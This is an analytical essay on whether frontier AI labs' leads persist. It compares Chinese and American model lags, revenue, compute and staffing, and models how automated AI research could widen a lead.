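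Investors have also backed several labs at once. Microsoft, OpenAI's main early backer, agreed in November 2025 to invest in Anthropic, and Nvidia has put money into both labs. Funding directly affects *c* in the formula. A follower that raises enough money to match the leader's compute can remove that part of its disadvantage, although it still needs time to build data centres and train a model.

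### The recoveries of xAI and Meta

In August 2026 two companies that had long been in the second tier released much stronger models in the same week. Axios reported that Grok 4.6, from Musk's xAI, scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis' index and just below Claude Fable 5. By then Musk had merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, and agreed to buy the AI coding company Cursor for $60 billion. The deals gave xAI more computing power, SpaceX's private data and a popular product.

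Meta started from further behind. After the disappointing launch of Llama 4 in April 2025, Mark Zuckerberg reorganized the company's AI work, invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the effort. This led to the Muse series, which includes Muse Spark. The August releases performed competitively at a much lower price, and one of them, Muse Glimmer, is an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop.

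The $60 billion and $14.3 billion deals were only part of the cost of catching up, as the companies spent billions more on chips, data centres and researchers' pay. But each deal also gave the buyer a stake in a working business. Both sums are still far above the roughly $1 billion that DeepSeek's chips reportedly cost.

The recoveries were also incomplete. A Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind the frontier labs, and a fund manager said he wouldn't say the two companies had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would surpass all current models within weeks, but in late October OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still had the top scores on the ECI.

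These cases fit the finding by Mertens and colleagues that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, which suggests that xAI relied more on abundant compute than on matching its rivals' methods. Patel's fourth step, that some force carrying knowledge between labs cancels the leader's advantage, is therefore only part of the explanation. Money also helped keep the race close, but it can do so only while the leader's advantage is something rivals can buy.

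## How far behind have Chinese labs stayed?

The US has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese labs can't easily catch up by buying more compute. Their progress is therefore a good test of how well followers keep up when they can't match the leader's compute. Estimates of their lag in 2026 range from a few weeks to nine months, and much of the disagreement comes from how people measure it.

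### Seven months on the ECI

Every model that has led the ECI since 2023 came from an American company. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to late 2025 Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch AI measured how long ago an American model had first beaten the score of the best Chinese model then available, treating scores within one point of each other as equal.

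A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a Chinese lab releases a better model, then drops at once. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. On Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, OpenAI's o3 stayed ahead of every Chinese model for more than nine months, until Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. The lag then fell to less than six months, because K2.5 also beat every American model older than GPT-5. Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 in April, a little over eight months after GPT-5's release.

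Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American models are closed, so the lag of open models behind closed ones approximates the Chinese lag. Epoch AI put the open-model lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026. Under a stricter rule with no allowance for measurement error, the same data give six months. The three-month figure probably understates the average Chinese lag because it includes open models from Meta, an American company.

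### The dispute over DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, put the lag at about eight months. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI fits the same kind of S-shaped curve as Epoch AI, but to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. It scores each model's ability on a scale where every 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

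On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it can't have picked the ones where V4 did badly. CAISI's estimate also fits the ECI, on which the best Chinese model passed GPT-5 in the same month.

### Why private tests show larger lags

V4 Pro's lag behind American models was much larger on some of CAISI's benchmarks than on others. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

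| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics contests | Public | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | Public | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | Public | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises | Public | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Semi-private | 46 | 63 | 79 |
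| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | Private | 44 | 60 | 78 |

One reason is that labs can tune their models to public tests or accidentally train on the questions. SWE-bench and PortBench both test software engineering, but V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 percentage points on SWE-bench, which is public, and by 16 on PortBench, which is private. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models to public benchmarks more aggressively than closed labs do, so it warns that its own four-month figure may be too low.

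Many public tests have also become too easy. On the invented benchmark used earlier to explain the ECI, a 10-point gap in capability produces a score difference of 38 percentage points in the middle of the range but less than two near the top. The best models' scores on CAISI's mathematics tests are close to the top, so these tests can hardly separate them.

The size of the gap also depends on the kind of task. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 percentage points on the hacking benchmark, even though that benchmark is public. CAISI found a similar pattern in November 2025, when Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking slightly outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics test (93% to 92%) but solved only 40% of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 74% for GPT-5. Chinese models seem to be weaker at long tasks with many steps, and CAISI's private software test consists of such tasks.

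A Chinese model has done very well on at least one private test. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, behind Claude Fable 5 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. AA-Briefcase tests office work with a fully private set of tasks. Secrecy alone therefore doesn't produce a large gap, and the difficulty and type of the tasks probably matter at least as much.

### GLM-5.2 and the gap in hacking

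Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Its lag appears to be two months shorter than DeepSeek V4's. But GLM-5.2 scored only 42% on PortBench, no better than V4 Pro, so most of the improvement came from other tests. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61% on PortBench.

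The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GLM-5.2's hacking skills in two ways. On 70 short tasks, each aimed at a particular skill, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. The other test used simulated computer networks, which a model has to break into and take over step by step without help. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 on that test, a lag of nearly seven months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares this with a lag of six to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

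UK AISI warns about this apparent progress because the American models that GLM-5.2 matched came out in February or earlier. The four-month figure therefore doesn't reflect the jumps in hacking ability that came with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April, which were among the largest UK AISI had recorded.

### Did Kimi K3 close the gap?

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes the shock in Silicon Valley, where people had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up.

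The case for near parity rests partly on K3's third place on Artificial Analysis' index, five weeks after Fable 5 came out. In Moonshot's own results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The technology site The Decoder reports that K3 was also the first Chinese model to take first place in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which means building websites and other things that users see.

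The Decoder also reports Epoch AI results that put K3 far behind on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3's hacking skills together, and their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a simulated 32-step attack and 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser.

| Test | Kimi K3 | American models |
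|---|---|---|
| Front-end coding, Arena rating | 1,679 | 1,631 (Fable 5) |
| Office work, AA-Briefcase rating | 1,543 | 1,574 (Fable 5) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 39% | Close to 90% for the best |
| Steps completed in the simulated attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 on average for the strongest |
| Browser flaws used to take full control | 0 of 41 | 20 on average for the strongest |

K3 was still better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which had completed 11 steps of the same attack. The testers did not estimate the lag in months and called the results preliminary, because they had run only a few tests.

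The first two rows are close to a tie. On the usual scale for such ratings, K3's 48-point advantage in front-end coding means voters would prefer its work about 57% of the time. The gaps in mathematics and hacking are much larger, so K3 caught up on some commercially important work but not on the hardest tasks.

K3 also needed a lot of computation to do this well. On AA-Briefcase it took nearly an hour per task and cost more than Claude Opus 4.8. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Moonshot ran all its benchmarks at maximum effort, where K3 usually produced far more text per answer than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. He put K3 at least four months behind, and his best guess was six. He thought Moonshot was closer in the later stages of training, where a lab teaches a model to do particular kinds of work, and further behind in the base model. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, also suspected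 that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the benchmarks, because the model was brittle in other ways.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 in August. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that the model beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important hacking benchmark. There is also outside evidence of its programming skill. The business news site KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects. Z.ai achieved this mainly by further training an existing base model on long, realistic programming tasks, which fits Mowshowitz's view of where Chinese labs are closest.

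Epoch AI's researchers then tried GLM-5.3 on real software. Companies often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 used this method to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each and with no human input. The researchers couldn't repeat this with Chrome, but the Firefox attacks show that a model months behind the frontier can still do serious damage.

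In October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with further training. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model took fourth place on Artificial Analysis' index, above GPT-6 Astra. It scored 55, compared with 44 for K3 on the same version of the index. Most of the gains were in programming and office work. On a test of scientific computing, Moonshot reports scores of 38% for K3.1 Pro, 63% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 68% for Astra.

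Six weeks later K3.1 Pro was 11 or 12 points behind the top closed models on the index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both released better models in between, so a gap that was small on K3.1 Pro's launch day was large by December.

### Closing or widening?

The main estimates in months show no steady trend in 2026:

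| Period or model tested | Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to late 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, ECI | 7 (range 4–14) |
| January–September 2025 | UK AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | 6–10 |
| January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, ECI | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | Five fields | 8 |
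| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | Overall, and hacking alone | 6 and 4 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | UK AISI | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Mowshowitz | Personal judgement | At least 4, probably 6 |

The most optimistic claims for China express the gap as a percentage instead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the performance gap at 10% to 15% over the year to spring 2026, 9% in May and 6% in June. In October the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3%. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap on Arena at 2.7%.

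Percentages like these are hard to interpret because they depend on where the scale starts. Arena's top ratings are around 1,500, so a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, which means voters would prefer the better model 56 times in 100. On the ECI, an 8-point gap behind a leader at 159 is only 5%, but it equals more than half a year of progress. Percentage gaps also shrink as tests become too easy, whether or not the follower is catching up.

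In November, Ahmed (2026) made the opposite claim in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warning of a lag of up to nine months. That would be slightly longer than any of the 2026 estimates in the table.

On Epoch AI's scores, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one has grown in points since 2025. The daily average lead was about 5 points in each half of 2025 and about 8 points from January to May 2026. At a rate of 14 points a year, those leads equal roughly four and seven months of progress.

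Progress at the top was even faster in the second half of 2026. The leading score was about 162 in early May and 174 on 9 November, so a lab six months behind on that date trailed by about 12 points. Mowshowitz had made the same point when he said that K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models but that "the months are denser now".

Chinese labs now take less time to match an American model than they did in 2024, when they caught up with GPT-4 after 14 months. But each month of lag now means a larger gap in capability.

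### Chips and export controls

According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year and both sides' training budgets grow fivefold each year, a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute should be about six months behind. If the compute needed falls only threefold a year, the lag should be about nine months. The measured lags mostly lie in or just below this range.

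The match may be partly luck. National totals include chips used to serve customers, and no single lab controls all of its country's supply. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Still, the calculation suggests that a shortage of compute is enough to explain most of the lag. Distillation and published research may have shortened it a little.

The shortage comes partly from export controls and partly from American companies having more money to spend on chips. Ahmed blames both the controls and the American crackdown on distillation for part of the pressure on Chinese labs. Bloomberg Intelligence thinks Chinese developers have responded by making more efficient models, possibly with somewhat worse performance. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs.

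On the same assumptions, tighter controls that doubled the ratio from seven to 14 would put a Chinese lab only another two or three months behind. Controls could have a larger effect on how many copies of a model a lab can run at once, which the lag doesn't measure.

### What a permanent follower can prove

The record of Chinese labs is good evidence that the frontier lead has not been growing quickly since 2023. Yi-34B, one of the best Chinese models of late 2023, trailed GPT-4 by 8 to 9 points. By mid-2026 the gap was about 8 points, whereas growth of 30% every half-year would have taken it past 30. The evidence is stronger because Chinese labs stayed this close with far fewer chips.

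The starting date matters, though. In May 2024, just after a Chinese model had matched GPT-4, the gap was only about 3 points. Had the gap grown 30% every six months from then, it would have reached 8 to 9 points by May 2026, close to the actual figure. The record therefore can't rule out a lead that began to grow later, from a small base.

Even if the gap is growing, the American lead may not be the cause. If only half the gap carried over every six months (*k* = 0.5), a chip shortage that added 4 points in each period would hold the gap at 8 points. A worse shortage would widen the gap without changing *k*.

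No Chinese lab has ever taken first place on the ECI, so none of this is evidence of turnover, but Patel's argument requires only that rivals keep up. Still, a country that is always six months behind must also wait six months for any capability that would speed up its AI research.

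## Have revenue, users, compute or staff made any lead grow?

In a 2023 pitch deck for potential investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The company sought as much as $5 billion over two years in the deck, which the news site TechCrunch obtained that April. It planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best one then available, according to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*. Anthropic said such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy.

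Anthropic was raising money, which gave it an obvious reason to predict that rivals would soon be unable to catch up, but the prediction can be tested because it includes dates. It refers to "companies", so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can keep overtaking one another without making it false. "Subsequent cycles" presumably means models trained from 2027 onward. The prediction will be false if a company outside the group with the best 2025 and 2026 models gets near first place after that, and true otherwise. A reasonable definition of "near" is within five ECI points, or about four months of progress at the recent pace.

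It is too early, in December 2026, to settle the question. But if users, money and staff were about to make it impossible for others to compete, the effect should already be visible in the figures.

### A billion users

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI was serving around a billion people, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If users' questions and corrections make a lead grow, the effect should be clearest at OpenAI.

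OpenAI's lead did not grow. The company lost first place on the ECI three times between early 2024 and October 2025, and its average margin over its best rival stayed at about 2 points. The margin might have shrunk without the extra users, so the data loop may exist, but if so, it was too weak to widen the lead. One possible reason is that the first hundred million users already ask most of the ordinary questions a lab could learn from, and the next seven hundred million mainly repeat them.

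Most of these users also take up OpenAI's computing power without paying for it. The company had just over 100 million paying users at the end of September, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Chips that are answering free users' questions can't run experiments at the same time, so a large lead in users could even slow a lab's research.

### Do coding tools teach a lab more?

Programming is a better candidate for a data loop. A coding session can show whether the program ran, whether it passed its tests and whether the programmer kept the change, while a chat often ends with no sign of whether the answer was right. This feedback is close to the automatic checking that DeepSeek used to train R1. A lab with a popular coding tool might therefore learn more from each user than OpenAI learns from each ChatGPT user.

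Anthropic has had the most popular tool among businesses. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in enterprise revenue after its coding tool, Claude Code, went viral. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) cites figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that put Anthropic's share of business spending on language model APIs at 55% by late 2026, close to double OpenAI's. When GPT-6 Astra took first place on the ECI in September, Claude Fable 5.1 stayed 3 points ahead of it in software engineering.

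All of this fits a coding loop, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Anthropic built better coding models and customers followed. Stronger evidence for the loop would be Claude improving fastest at the work Claude Code's customers do most, and improving more at that work than OpenAI's models do. A 3-point gap on one date can't show that. The loop also requires customers to let Anthropic train on their private code, which companies have good reasons to refuse.

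OpenAI's recovery in coding is evidence against a strong self-reinforcing loop. Axios reported in the spring that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had rapidly closed the gap with Claude Code, even though Anthropic had more business customers to learn from.

Those customers can also leave easily. According to the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many contracts let them cut back or stop with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Several business leaders told Axios that their IT departments were avoiding long commitments so they could switch. When a rival releases a better model, users and their data can move to it within weeks.

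### How OpenAI lost the revenue lead

OpenAI also lost its early lead in revenue to Anthropic. Epoch AI found that after each company reached $1 billion in annualized revenue, OpenAI's revenue grew about 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. At those rates, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in mid-2026. According to the trade blog SaaStr, it did so that April, when Anthropic reported revenue of $30 billion a year and OpenAI reported $2 billion a month, or about $24 billion a year.

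Annualized figures like these take a recent month or so and multiply it up, and they can be slippery. In October OpenAI reported about $50 billion, which was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. Quarterly revenue is safer:

| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
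| July–September 2025 | About $3.8 billion | $1.4 billion | 0.4 times |
| April–June 2026 | About $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | 1.7 times |
| July–September 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion | 1.7 times |

Anthropic's figures come from its amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's come from press reports, with the first calculated from its growth over the year. The comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. This accounting difference is too small to explain the change over time.

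The table omits Google because its parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its money from businesses other than AI. Alphabet can pay for AI research with search advertising revenue whether or not Gemini leads.

Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI grew from about $5 billion in the second quarter to $7 billion in the third, but the ratio of their revenues did not grow. The ratio matters more for a self-reinforcing lead, because a follower's lag depends on how many times more compute the leader has. Suppose Anthropic turned its whole revenue advantage into compute and had 1.7 times as much as OpenAI, with both budgets tripling each year. OpenAI would be about two months behind if the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, or three months behind if it falls threefold. The lag would stay the same until the ratio changed, even if the gap in dollars kept growing.

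Price competition also limits the loop. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery partly to aggressive price cuts. Anthropic's own price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, according to Nolan. A follower with patient investors can cut prices and so reduce the income that is supposed to extend the leader's lead.

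### The follower spent more

The idea that revenue reinforces a lead also assumes that the company that earns more can spend more. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI earned less than Anthropic but spent more, and investors covered both companies' shortfalls. Anthropic had operating expenses of $17.5 billion on revenue of $17 billion. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, which implies expenses of about $21 billion.

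They have done so for both companies in turn:

| Date | Company | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic | – | $380 billion |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | $11 billion so far | $1.25 trillion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | $107 billion | $1.5 trillion |

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* that the May round made Anthropic the most valuable AI start-up. Its last entry combines the stock market listing with a private sale of shares.

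Capital helped labs that were behind to catch up. Anthropic raised money while it was well behind OpenAI in sales, and OpenAI has since raised money while behind Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) takes Anthropic's building programme as evidence that a shortage of finance is unlikely to stop a leading lab from getting more compute soon.

Pejic thinks this is about to end. He argues that access to capital is now a major barrier, and that Anthropic can sell shares to the public while OpenAI can't yet. In his view, a disappointing listing would make it harder for OpenAI to raise more. He expects a race between Anthropic and Google. Eight days earlier, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, had described a race between Anthropic and OpenAI instead.

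Pejic is right that investors could turn a small difference in performance into a large difference in funding. Anthropic's shares rose by about a third in the week to 1 December, partly on news of its models' results in cryptography. If a research result can make it that much cheaper for a company to raise capital within days, a lead can bring in money faster than sales alone would allow. But OpenAI was still raising money at a valuation above a trillion dollars, so his prediction had not come true by early December.

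A company can also lose a revenue lead. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and as of June its customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. If a rival's model drew those customers away, Anthropic would still owe the money, and its lower revenue would make it harder to fund better models and win customers back.

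### Who has the chips?

Revenue and investment affect capability mainly through compute. Epoch AI has estimated how much compute each of five labs was using for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Lab | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
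| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI had multiplied its compute 17-fold in two years. At the end of 2025 it led in users and revenue, probably led in compute, and had the top model on the ECI. It lost the revenue lead in April 2026 and first place on the ECI no later than November. If its advantages strongly reinforced one another, 2026 should have been its best year.

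One reason is that the advantage was small. OpenAI had 46% more compute than Anthropic on the central estimates, which is worth only one or two months by the same formula as before.

Compute also doesn't reliably predict how labs rank within the group. Google had about as much compute as OpenAI and designs its own chips, but it has held first place for only 45 days since GPT-4. Meta had more than 80% of Anthropic's total at a time when Meta had no competitive model. A lab seems to need something like a million H100s to compete, but increasing that to one and a half million seems to help much less.

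How a lab divides its compute between research and serving users may matter as much as how much it has. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Kahn. The years and the accounting differ, but Anthropic could have had nearly as much compute for research as OpenAI with less compute overall.

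Since then Anthropic has been catching up in the total as well. Its spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026.

Turning revenue into chips proved slow and expensive. Amodei had said in February that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some rivals, and taekim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI later presented its larger supply to investors as a major advantage. When demand for Claude jumped, Anthropic had to buy compute on short contracts at much higher prices than it paid under its long-term deals. This was the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter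 to a loss of $567 million in the third.

Much of the money also goes to competitors. Anthropic rents compute from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and between May and October it agreed to deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Google and SpaceX also train frontier models, so part of what Anthropic earns from being ahead can fund their attempts to overtake it. The prospectus also warns that these suppliers could put their own needs first when compute is short. In response, Anthropic plans to lease dedicated data centres from other partners, which would let it keep more of the benefit of its lead. If the plan works, revenue will do more to reinforce that lead than it has so far.

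### Staff

Anthropic grew from around 500 employees in late 2023 to about 2,300 two years later, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI held first place on the ECI for most of that period, so a lab could recruit quickly without leading. Money and a strong position in one market, such as coding, may have been enough.

The evidence on which labs gain when staff move between them is thin. The study of online professional profiles found that a rising share of AI hires went to top firms. This fits a group of companies extending its lead over everyone else better than one company extending its lead over the rest of the group. Headcounts can't settle the question, because they mix researchers with sales staff and don't show where anyone worked before.

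Google is the closest test of how losing staff affects a lab. Gemini 4 Argon scored within 3 points of first place on the ECI two months after Axios described an exodus of Google's researchers. But work on that model probably began before they left, so any damage may not appear until 2027.

If staff made leads grow, senior researchers would keep moving, on balance, to whichever lab was ahead, and that lab would then progress faster. Such a flow is plausible, but nothing in the ECI record suggests that leading labs progressed faster as a result, since the labs that took first place soon lost it.

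### How many labs are still in contention?

The number of companies that could take first place can fall even while first place keeps changing hands. The next table counts the labs within 5 ECI points of the top on the same date in three successive years, based mainly on Epoch AI's scores from May 2026. The counts are minimums because some labs' best models lack reliable scores.

| Date | Top model | Labs within 5 points | Closest Chinese lab |
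|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 4: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, one Chinese lab | About 3 points behind |
| 31 May 2025 | o3 | 3: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | DeepSeek, 5.1 points behind |
| 31 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 4: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta | Moonshot, 7.8 points behind |

The group did not shrink over these two years, though its membership changed. The test also became harder to pass, because five points equalled about ten months of progress in early 2024 but only about four months in 2026. Measured in months, the top of the field has therefore become more crowded.

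A difference of one lab between years means very little, because the count depends heavily on the date chosen. On 1 January 2025, soon after o1's release, no other lab was within 5 points of OpenAI. By the end of that July, at least four were, as xAI and Alibaba had joined Google and Anthropic.

Fewer companies seem to be near the top in late 2026. On 23 October, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within 3 points of one another. By 26 November, Parekh had the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic level at about 174, while Gemini 4 Argon, the best Google model in the October figures, had scored 166. Unless a newer Gemini does better, only OpenAI and Anthropic remain within 5 points of the top score. It is too soon to tell whether this is a trend or an ordinary gap between Google's releases.

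The clearest change is the higher cost of competing. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. The $1 billion it sought in its pitch deck for 18 months of work would have covered about nine days of its compute and infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026. Some of the added spending goes to serving customers, but a new company would still need far more money than xAI did when it started in 2023. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they can't easily fund this spending from sales.

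The evidence so far supports the deck's prediction that costs would rise, but its claim about their effect was too strong. That claim has already failed if applied to 2025 alone. OpenAI and Google had the best models that year, and Anthropic's best, Claude Opus 4.5, finished it about 4 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro, but Anthropic took first place within a year. Meta also gained ground. It began 2026 far behind, and in April it released Muse Spark, which scored 2.6 points below the leading model. However, both companies already had around a million H100s, so neither case shows that a company without that many could do the same.

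The prediction about 2027 and later therefore remains open. It would fail if xAI, Moonshot or a new company came within 5 points of the top with a model trained after 2026. It would succeed if OpenAI and Anthropic kept swapping first place every seven weeks while every other lab fell 20 points behind. A count of leadership changes would not show that gap, because first place would change hands as often as it does now.

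## Could automated AI research turn a short lead into a long one?

Money, users and staff have not made any lead in AI grow so far, and Patel assumes in the fifth step that the next feedback loop won't either. People who reject that step think the past is a poor guide to automated AI research. They argue that revenue and data gave the leader more of something rivals could also get, whereas automated researchers would increase how much progress the leader makes in a month. A lead of a few months would then be worth far more than it is today.

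*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on delegating AI research to AI, quotes frontier labs' expectation that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". In *Automating AI Research* (Import AI, 2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% or higher chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement.

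### How three months become thirty

Suppose two labs follow the same path, with one always three months behind the other. Measure their progress in months at today's pace, so that a lab working at today's speed gains 1 unit a month. If *P*(*t*) is the leader's position at time *t*, and the follower is where the leader was *L* months ago, then

gap = *P*(*t*) − *P*(*t* − *L*) = *L* × the leader's average speed over the last *L* months

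At today's speed, a lab three months behind the leader trails by three months' worth of progress. If AI takes over the leader's research and makes it ten times as fast, the gap grows over the next three months to 30 months' worth of progress at today's speed. The follower also speeds up once it reaches the level at which the leader did, so it still reaches each level exactly three months after the leader. In the table, each lab makes 60 months' worth of progress at the faster speed, then returns to today's speed.

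| Month | Leader's position | Follower's position | Gap, in months of today's progress | Lag, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 3 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| 7 | 61 | 40 | 21 | 3 |
| 9 | 63 | 60 | 3 | 3 |

At 14 ECI points a year, a gap of 3 months' progress is 3.5 points and a gap of 30 months' progress is 35 points, nearly the distance between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. Three months after the leader slows down, the gap is back to its original size. In terms of the factor *k*, the lead first reinforces itself, then persists, then shrinks, while the lag stays the same.

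### What would make the lag grow

The lag grows only if the follower takes longer than the leader to cover the same ground:

new lag = old lag + follower's time − leader's time

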